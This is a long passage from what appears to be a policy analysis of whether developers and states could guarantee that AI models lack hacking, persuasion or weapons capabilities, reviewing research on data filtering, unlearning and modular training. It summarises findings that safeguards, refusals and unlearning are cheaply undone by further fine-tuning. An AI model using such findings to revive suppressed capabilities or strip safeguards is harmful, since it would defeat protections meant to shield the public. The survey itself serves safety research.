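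The phrase "did not explicitly train" comes from Anthropic, the model's developer, which has an obvious reason to prefer that account to one in which it taught a model to hack. AISI independently tested Mythos Preview and confirmed a step up over earlier models, but such tests don't reveal how a model acquired its abilities. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, its published safety assessment, that scores rose sharply on many benchmarks at once. A general cause could produce that pattern, but so could intensive training in many areas, including security. The word "explicitly" also allows for coding exercises that happened to involve security flaws.

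If the statement is accurate, the hacking skill came from improvements in writing code and working without supervision, both of which Anthropic wanted, and not simply from the model's size. A state that only told its developers not to train for hacking would still have got Mythos Preview. To avoid it, the state might have had to hold back progress in programming, one of the things customers most want from these models.

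According to the same account, Anthropic had written a month before announcing Mythos Preview that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. At least one generation of models therefore had much of the defensive skill without the offensive one. This is encouraging because it shows that the two skills, though they overlap a great deal, aren't identical, so a developer could aim to keep only the defensive one. However, the gap closed within one generation, apparently without anyone trying to close it.

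A capability can also appear when a model becomes able to join skills it already has. Anthropic's researchers say they were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Carlini and colleagues describe a case in which the model linked four separate flaws in a web browser to get past two layers of protection. A model that found all four but couldn't plan how to use them together would have been much less dangerous, but it might have scored the same on a test of finding flaws. That planning is a general skill, which a model also needs to book a complicated trip or fix a bug that runs through several files.

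Sometimes people combine a model's component skills into a new capability after training has finished, as they did when they found out how to prompt GPT-3 to reason step by step. Engineers at Anthropic used a simple setup to look for unknown flaws with Mythos Preview: a sealed-off computer, a program's source code, tools to run it, and a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. A capability can therefore appear without any change to the weights, because somebody has thought of a better way to use them. A developer cannot rule this out by choosing the training data, since the component skills may all be unobjectionable.

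### What a common factor would mean for removing one skill

If AI skills rise together, it may not be possible to separate them. The usual evidence that they rise together comes from benchmark statistics. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to a large table of models' benchmark scores. The method first finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, no single sum would capture much. The first sum captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark with a large weight in it counted in the same direction. Models that did well on hard science questions tended to do well on programming and puzzles too.

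Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a much higher figure of 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. A high figure is less surprising with so few benchmarks, all testing knowledge, mathematics or code. He also finds that the share falls to 64% among models released since September 2024, many of which specialise in reasoning, but there are only four such models in his sample and he doesn't claim that the fall is statistically established.

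Benchmark scores correlate partly because models have improved over time. Early models were bad at everything and recent ones are good at most things, so any two benchmarks will tend to agree if the comparison covers models from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI warns of this in its own comparison of pairs of benchmarks, which found a median rank correlation of 0.73. At that correlation, a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for only about 53% (0.73 squared) of the variation in its rank on another.

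Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce the same table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because their customers want them all. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because of a second component in its analysis, on which Claude models stood out as good at using computers to carry out tasks and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. This seemed to reflect Anthropic's priorities at the time. It is only tentative evidence, because the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

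A guarantee would be easier to give in the contingent world, where the by-product claim is mostly false. A developer could keep a skill out by not doing the work that produces it, and the skill would have correlated with others in the past only because developers had always chosen to do that work. In the deep world, the developer would have to make the whole model worse or find a way to stop its general ability from applying to one kind of task. Removing some facts might not be enough, because the model might still be able to work them out.

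The size of the common factor, though, doesn't measure how hard it would be to remove a capability. The factor describes how models differ from one another, given how companies have trained them. Removal changes a single model, and a correlation between models can't be used to predict how that change will affect its other skills. Human intelligence tests also share a common factor, which typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation between people, according to Krakauer. People with very high scores can still be unable to read Portuguese. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity causes it, and only such a capacity would make removal hard.

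Other evidence suggests that a model's skills depend on its training data as well as on how well it predicts text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) corresponds closely to its capabilities across changes in size and design, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. When the data differ, the correspondence can fail. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but had dramatically different capabilities.

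A strong common factor does support the forecast that if the next model is much better overall, it will probably be better at the forbidden skill too, unless somebody intervenes. That is close to what Patell and Guest need for their argument. But the forecast is most reliable for skills that resemble the benchmarks, and none of the twelve benchmarks that count most in Epoch AI's first component tests hacking, persuasion or the search for hidden nuclear forces.

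### Cyberattacks, influence and weapons compared

The claim that these capabilities emerge as by-products is strongest for cyberattacks. Hacking overlaps with programming, models already train on large amounts of code, and a computer can immediately check whether an attempt has worked. One developer says it didn't aim for this ability. AISI has also measured a long rise in models' hacking skill. Two years before Mythos Preview, they could barely complete beginner-level tasks. An American government that wanted to promise that AI systems lack this capability should assume that it will have to suppress it continually.

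Influence only partly fits this pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that a model's persuasive power depends on both its scale and its post-training, the further training that developers do after pretraining. The study compared 17 models in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. The researchers concluded that future gains were more likely to come from new post-training techniques than from larger models. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people fear most, had a smaller effect than either scale or post-training.

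This counts against the by-product claim only in part. If the most persuasive systems need training aimed at persuasion, a state could decline to do it and leave its developers' normal work alone, but it would give up only the persuasiveness that this training adds. Ordinary developers might also avoid such training, since the study found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But a model that knows a great deal and writes quickly will be persuasive whether or not anyone wanted it to be, as the later contest with elite debaters also suggested. Whatever raised persuasion in the study's experiments tended to do so by packing more information into the conversation. Simply instructing a model to argue with information also helped, and that requires no extra training.

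The ability to do military engineering cheaply looks like a by-product of training AI for civilian engineering, rather than of general progress in language models. Pimpale noted that AI's engineering skills lag behind its software skills, which suggests that general progress doesn't improve every skill at the same rate. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised data and practice tasks for particular industries, which they might not do if general progress produced the same skills. If developers train models to do engineering for makers of cars and commercial satellites, the models would also gain most of the skills needed to design weapons, even though the state hadn't asked for them.

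The claim that capabilities could appear without anyone adding them is weakest for finding hidden nuclear forces. The pretraining data includes the published science, but the recordings and images that would reveal a particular submarine or launcher are largely secret. Commercial developers don't have them, so an intelligence service would have to supply them. AlphaGo is a precedent for this kind of specialized system. It played Go better than any human because its developers trained it for Go, and it could do nothing else. A state could choose not to build a system like that for finding submarines, and that would be a real limit on what it could do.

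Leaving a capability out of a model would not completely guarantee its absence. A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, so an intelligence service with a sufficiently capable general model might only need to give it the secret recordings and the tools to search them. How well a general model would do this is not publicly known. If it did well, the capability would come from combining an ordinary model with the state's own files, and the developer would have had no opportunity to leave it out.

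## How does keeping a capability out differ from not adding it?

Some capabilities, such as finding submarines, will probably stay out of a model as long as nobody sets out to add them. But the ability to hack seems to come with ordinary progress in programming, so a developer that wants to keep it out has to take deliberate steps to do so.

Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to break into computers. It could refrain from deliberately building the skill, never giving the model a practice network to attack or a special collection of attack code. It could prevent the skill from forming by excluding material about attacks from the training data. It could remove the skill from the finished model by changing the weights. Or it could leave the skill in the model and restrict how people use it.

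| Level of effort | What it costs | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining | The specialised products that the developer decides not to build | Whatever the model learns from ordinary data and practice |
| Preventing | A filter, a new training run, and the harmless material that the filter throws out | Whatever the filter missed, and whatever the model can work out or learn later |
| Removing | Some extra training, and some damage to related skills | Often the capability itself, suppressed but easy to revive |
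| Restricting | Constant monitoring, and some legitimate users turned away | The whole capability |

AI companies already routinely restrict how their models' capabilities can be used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, has safeguards that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cyber work, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. These safeguards would give a rival state little assurance, because a government that controlled the model could have them switched off.

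Not adding a capability is enough to keep it out only if a model needs something special to acquire it. Otherwise, developers have to prevent the capability or remove it. A little further training tends to bring back a capability that was edited out of a finished model, so some researchers have looked instead at what the model is trained on.

### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI trained language models from scratch with and without weapons-related biology in the training data. They measured the models' knowledge of the subject with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. The questions are harmless in themselves, but someone who can answer them probably also knows related things that are dangerous.

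The training data held over 400 million documents, far too many for people to read, so the team built a filter with two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, which a separate language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subject. Searching every document for these terms takes almost no computation, and about 91% of documents pass at once because they contain fewer than two. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on some 198,000 labelled examples to tell the target subject from ordinary biology. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents in the training data, such as a school textbook that uses the word "pathogen" several times.

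O'Brien and colleagues compared two main filter settings. The strong filter removes every document with two blocked terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase on more specialised text. The weak filter does the same in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96%. Both settings err towards removing too much.

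Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining documents twice, so that every model had the same amount of training. Even the version of the filter that needed the most computing added only 0.83% to the computing used for training.

| Model | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | The same subject, without seeing the options together | Average on general tests |
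|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The team used two formats because models can answer some multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version, but on ordinary multiple choice they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Test-taking tricks may explain some of that remaining lead, and a rival state would want to know how much.

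Filtering barely reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered it by half a percentage point, and the weak filter came with a gain of nearly two points, which could be chance or a side effect of the changed mix of text.

For a guarantee, the most important result is the filtered models' resistance to tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained these models further on the forbidden subject, for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 305 million tokens. They report substantial resistance up to that point, which is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after the original training had withstood. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

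The team also rewrote the forbidden documents to include errors and trained models on them, hoping that models taught false information would be harder to retrain than models taught nothing on the subject. This failed, and training on the false versions often raised scores, perhaps because the models learned the vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of extra training "is not a very large amount", and it used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. They suggest that the real obstacle for an attacker is finding good material to train on, noting that WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This argument is reasonable for a criminal who downloads an open model, but it fails for a state that has given a guarantee, because the filter has already separated out the dangerous documents. The developer can keep them, and if it destroys them to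 reassure a rival, it can collect the same public documents and run the filter again.

Companies have also begun to filter training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut the model's margin above random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. That reduction helps against misuse, but the model kept about two-thirds of the margin, so the capability was far from absent. OpenAI says it filtered the data for an open-weight model, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Other developers filter for different reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)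 describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

Outsiders can't judge most of this. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what the leading developers had published and found no precise account of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" because they worry about competitors and copyright.

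### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can throw out a long harmless article because of one bad paragraph, or let through a bad sentence in an article about something else. The sentences it misses can matter more than they seem to, because a model can learn from small amounts of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, and it picked up some basic French from the few words of French that some of them quoted.

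Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used a classifier to mark passages about the unwanted subject, then either left those passages in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject because small models can learn enough of it for the loss of that knowledge to be noticeable. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

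The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured the compute slowdown, which is how many times as much computing a filtered model used in training as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, blanking out tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, so if the filtered model had cost $7 million to train, an unfiltered one costing $1,000 would have matched it on medicine. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

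This measure makes the method look more effective than it is, because the filter acts directly on the model's ability to predict those words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and also gave their largest models medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of questions. When asked ordinary health questions, they used medical words but almost never correctly. One described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The filtered models did slightly worse in biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

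Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. Unfiltered models improve at medicine with size, and filtered ones improve more slowly, so the gap between them widens. This is encouraging for a guarantee, which would have to cover the largest models in the world. But the largest model tested had about a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3, released in 2020. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few passages the filter misses.

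Those passages are hard to eliminate. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, and a large enough model will still learn most other subjects from what remains, but it will perform somewhat worse on everything. A leading state would also have trouble producing good labels. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to help with this, but a state building the world's most capable model has no better model to use. They did find that a token classifier could outperform the weak labels it was trained on, whereas a document classifier couldn't.

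Filtering need not interfere with other safeguards. A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, models trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing other requests notably more often. Models trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

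Rathi and Radford also note that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could put the missing subject back fairly efficiently and offer the complete model to trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) goes further with a method that gathers the unwanted knowledge into one set of weights that the developer can delete, so a single training run yields a model with the knowledge and one without. Both approaches suit a company that trusts some of its customers, but a rival state would see them as defective, because a state that had promised to have no such capability would keep the means to restore it.

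### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Filtering can also be tested on systems that don't use human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in such strings. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, using a design called ESM-2. They removed nested sets of viral proteins from the training data, ranging from only those of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

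Filtering made all the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected how well they predicted others. Maiwald and colleagues also had the models rank mutations by their predicted effect on how a protein works, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the largest model's correlation with the measurements was 0.196 higher than the smallest model's without a filter, but only 0.071 higher with all viruses filtered out. For other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 either way. So Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has more effect in larger models also appears in a very different kind of data, though Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

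In the model with 650 million weights, widening the filter to remove 42 times as many proteins increased the damage to viral prediction by a factor of only about 1.6. The wider filter did not noticeably harm the model's other predictions, which suggests that a cautious developer in this field could filter out more than strictly necessary.

The safeguard was cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered models. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. By a standard rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), that is less than 0.5% of the computing used to train the model originally. They also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

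The case for capability guarantees rested partly on the hope that adding knowledge to a model would be much harder than undoing a refusal. These experiments suggest that it is more than ten times harder, but still very cheap for a government. The cost rises with the size of the model. If it stayed at half of one per cent of the training cost, restoring a subject to a model that cost $1 billion to train would take about $5 million, a small sum for a defence ministry.

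Whether it would stay there is unclear. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more. These shares are not directly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

When the filter in the protein study removed only some virus families, the models remained about as good as before on the families still in the data, and did not make up for the missing ones by generalising. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a reason to control access to data. The result also supports the view that a model trained without recordings of submarines would be poor at finding them.

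However, training on harmless data restored some of the lost capability. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Depending on the test, this closed between a third and two-thirds of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same measurements also improved and stayed well ahead. Still, a government could keep its promise not to use the forbidden data, and its model could regain part of the forbidden skill as scientists improved it for other work.

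### Hacking, persuasion and weapons

All three experiments concern biology or medicine, which are well suited to filtering. Weapons-related biology has its own vocabulary, which most writing on other subjects never uses. When O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier to be less cautious, it flagged less than 1% of documents.

They suspect that filtering works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small part of the data. Two other teams had found that models trained on data filtered for toxic language were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. A model can be rude without having read any particular document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on a wider set of studies and similarly concludes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets broad fields of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours.

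Military technology comes closest to the biology case. Writing about missile guidance or underwater sound uses specialized vocabulary, so a filter could probably find most of it, and a model trained without it would have large gaps in its knowledge. But Pimpale worried about the capability to do cheap engineering in general, which commercial satellite makers want as much as militaries do. A filter broad enough to remove that capability would make the model useless to much of industry.

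Programming has no clear boundary between harmless and harmful knowledge. A blocklist for hacking would need words such as "memory", "permission" and "overflow", which are common in ordinary programming manuals. A classifier could do better by picking out articles that explain how researchers broke into a system, but defenders learn from the same articles. Removing them might not be enough, since Mythos Preview also found flaws that nobody had described. Developers also improve their models' programming through reinforcement learning, and a text filter has nothing to remove from a coding exercise that doesn't mention attacks.

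Rathi and Radford recognise a version of this problem. Their classifier finds passages about a subject, but a developer wants to remove whatever makes the model better at it. The two mostly overlap for medical facts, but for hacking, a well-written guide to how operating systems manage memory could help the model more than a news report about a famous break-in.

There is one sign that a model can improve at programming without improving at hacking. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, which reproduces the company's announcement, says Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi summarises the result as hacking skills similar to those of the previous model, Opus 4.6, and better general capabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model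 improved at programming.

If a model's programming can improve greatly without its hacking improving too, a guarantee about cyberattacks looks more feasible than the history of Mythos Preview suggests. But the company's phrase could cover anything from filtering data to adjusting the model later, and measuring how much these efforts achieved would require comparing Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Opus 4.7 is also less capable than Mythos Preview overall, so its hacking might have lagged behind even without these efforts.

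Persuasion is the least promising capability to filter out of training data. People try to persuade one another in advertisements, sermons, court judgments and restaurant reviews, so a filter would have to remove a large part of ordinary writing. Removing only propaganda manuals would not do much, because AI systems out-argued expert debaters mainly by supplying more information more quickly. Developers may achieve more by not training systems specifically to persuade than by filtering.

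### Building narrow systems instead

Since filtering works best on whole subjects, a developer could leave out nearly every subject except one. The protein models, for example, were trained on no English text or code, so they can't write a speech or attack a network, even without a filter. This limit would also be very hard to undo. A few hours of extra training can restore a protein model's ability to work with a family of viruses, but teaching it to hack would amount to building another model. For any capability outside the system's field, training on one subject gives much stronger assurance than filtering.

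Specialising a model does not guarantee that it lacks dangerous capabilities within its own field. Maiwald and colleagues note that specialised biology models drive rapid advances in biotechnology but could also help someone design dangerous pathogens. Similarly, a narrow programming assistant could help someone hack. If it takes instructions in English, it also has to learn from ordinary English text, which gives it some ability to persuade.

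A rule that permitted only narrow systems would still allow some of the most dangerous ones. A system for finding submarines, for example, needs no knowledge of law or poetry. The two states would therefore have to agree on which narrow systems to forbid, and such systems are cheap enough to build easily on the side. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, training their largest model from scratch would cost roughly $20,000.

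Specialised systems lose a lot by not being general. A protein model can't read the scientific literature, explain its predictions to a doctor or notice that a method from another field would help, so people have to do that work at human speed. A state could reduce the loss by building many specialised systems and having its experts pass results between them, although experts could also combine such systems for military purposes. The state still could not have powerful AI in Patell and Guest's sense, since that is general by definition. The United States would be giving up powerful AI altogether to reassure its rivals about some of its uses.

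## Can a capability be removed once it has been learned?

Filtering only works if the developer decides what to leave out before training begins. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and a developer that finds an unexpected capability like this after training would have to filter the data and pay to train the model again. Editing the finished model would be much cheaper. Researchers call this unlearning, and they have mostly found that their edits hide a capability without removing it.

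### Hidden or gone

A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because something keeps the knowledge out of its answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so anyone who only asked them questions would have concluded that neither knew Korean.

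Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to imitate an oracle, a model that had never learned Korean. When they then trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, when a model that had learned multiplication and division imitated one trained only on addition and subtraction. A model can therefore behave as if it never had a capability and still regain it with a little training.

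Further training can show whether a capability was removed or only blocked, because learning a subject from scratch takes many more examples than undoing a block. But if a model recovers a skill after 200 training steps, it is hard to say whether that is few enough to prove that the skill was there all along. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by testing models on facts that the further training could not have taught them.

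They began with a strict definition. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really removed the date, the final weights would look no different, apart from chance, in a world where the right answer was 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

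To estimate how much information unlearning leaves in a model's weights, Deeb and Roger used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, unlearn all the facts in a set, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Since the retraining facts didn't reveal the held-out ones, correct answers beyond the level of guessing had to come from information still in the weights. With each of the three unlearning methods they tried, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

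That percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing on a four-option test already scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be about 53%, which would restore roughly four-fifths of its lead over guessing. Most of the information still survived. Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning works better on facts researchers have just taught a model than on facts from its original training, so a developer who tests a method on planted facts may overrate it.

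Their experiment used isolated facts and left out questions that depended on skill. The arithmetic experiment is probably the closer comparison for a capability such as hacking.

### How unlearning works

The developer starts with two collections of examples. The forget set contains the unwanted material, and the retain set contains material that the model should still handle well. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains on both at once in opposite directions, by minimising

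L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

L_forget is the model's error on the forget set, and L_retain is its error on the retain set. Because L_forget has a minus sign, training increases it while keeping L_retain small. The developer chooses α, the weight on L_retain. Without the L_retain term, the quickest way to increase L_forget would be to ruin the whole model. Deeb and Roger's main results come from settings where the model loses no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

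Other methods keep the two parts but change the first. One, entropy maximisation, trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability when it sees forbidden text, so that its output carries no information. Another, representation misdirection, works on activations, the numbers a model computes between its layers as it processes text. It pushes the activations for forbidden text in a random direction and keeps those for other text close to their original values.

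Circuit breaking also works on activations. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered biology models with a model trained this way. They added small sets of trainable weights at six of the model's layers. On harmless text, the training penalises any change in the activations. On harmful text, it turns them at right angles to the originals, which should scramble the information they carried.

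Circuit breaking worked better than filtering in one respect. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models biology questions along with the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, but the models with circuit breaking still failed. However, further training on harmless text quickly undid some safeguards, including circuit breaking. No combination of defences they tested worked when the researchers both trained the models further on the subject and supplied the summaries.

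An earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, points to a likely reason why such edits are shallow. It found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A small change is enough to make the outputs look right, and after that, a deeper change does not improve the value of the formula above.

Deeper edits risk damaging useful skills closely related to the one being removed. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous requests in a technical subject share most of their vocabulary, and that a model processes them in much the same way until its later layers. A request to repair a software flaw may differ from a request to exploit it mainly in the user's goal. Methods that protect general knowledge can therefore still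 harm these related skills. For hacking, they are the defensive skills that a state would most want to keep.

### How much further training the edits withstand

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that adversaries can consistently undo the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often claim that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers tested them, the best result was several hundred steps, and the longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

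Several hundred training steps is very little. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The gap between the durability that a method's inventors report and what others find also weakens a guarantee, because the first durability figures a rival saw would come from the state making the promise.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings of each. It counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. Every model, under the attack that worked best on it, scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it helped with harmful requests. Other researchers had specially hardened five of the models, one of them with circuit breaking. The study measured whether models refuse, so it is not direct evidence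 about missing knowledge. It does suggest how these defences would fare against a government, which would have time to try many approaches.

A newer idea is to make the model hard to teach. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method that briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the internal units that become more active. It then pushes those units in the real model so far towards "off" that further training can barely adjust the weights behind them. The method relies on a guess that later training on the same subject with different material will need the same units. Given the record that Casper and colleagues describe, a rival would be wise to wait for outside tests before relying on the method.

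### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Lee and colleagues' first experiment included a third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the oracle. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The researchers realised they could use this to make unlearning last. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already do it to produce cheaper models. If a developer applies unlearning to a model and then distils it into a fresh one, the new model copies the behaviour but not the capability hidden in the old weights.

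They tried this with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and representation misdirection. In every case the new model was more resistant to relearning than the one it had copied, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the first step had worked. In the arithmetic test, representation misdirection left a model that got 62% of additions and subtractions right and 6.8% of multiplications and divisions. Entropy maximisation left a model that scored 80% and 1.3% on the same problems, and distilling that model gave the better result.

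Distilling into a fresh model means training one from scratch. To save some of the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repaired it by distillation. They calculated the damaged weights as

θ_damaged = (1 − m) · θ + m · s · N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, s sets the scale of the noise and m sets the amount of damage. With m at 0 the model is unchanged, and with both m and s at 1 it is back to a random start. More damage gave more resistance and made the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. This took 60% to 80% of the computing and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

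Those models had about 100 million weights. The researchers also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model about twenty times larger, and tested it for knowledge relevant to biological weapons and hacking. The method again made the unlearning more durable, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by nearly 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

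This is the best evidence so far that developers can remove a capability after a model has learned it. Removal also deals with unforeseen capabilities better than filtering does, because developers can act once a capability appears, without sorting the whole training collection. But a model can know English without knowing Korean, whereas Mythos Preview's hacking ability seems to have grown out of its programming and reasoning skills. A new model that copied those skills might therefore learn to hack as well. The hacking test on Gemma measured knowledge, so it would probably not detect this.

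Lee and colleagues claim at most to match a model trained on filtered data, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the effects of filtering are easy to reverse.

### Confining a capability to removable weights

Unlearning is difficult partly because a model's knowledge of a subject is spread through weights that it also uses for other things. Some researchers have therefore tried to control where the model stores this knowledge during its original training. Normally, every training example can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer decides which weights each kind of text can change, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a known set of weights.

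*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a training method that reserves a small share of the units in each layer for the forbidden subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with no clear label can change all the weights. After training, the method sets the reserved weights to zero.

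Gradient routing tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. When a filter misses a forbidden document, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled forbidden text. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, the share that leaked into the other weights was lower in larger models.

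In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then measured how much biology text each kind of model needed to predict the subject as well as a model that had never lost it.

| How the researchers kept biology out | Further training needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning by representation misdirection | 13 million tokens |
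| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to reserved weights, then deleting them | 92 million tokens |

Confinement lasted seven times as long as unlearning but no longer than the stricter filter, and it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap between filtering and unlearning in medicine, where filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method.

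In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removes the model's capability in that subject. One training run closely matched the results of five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the compute. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

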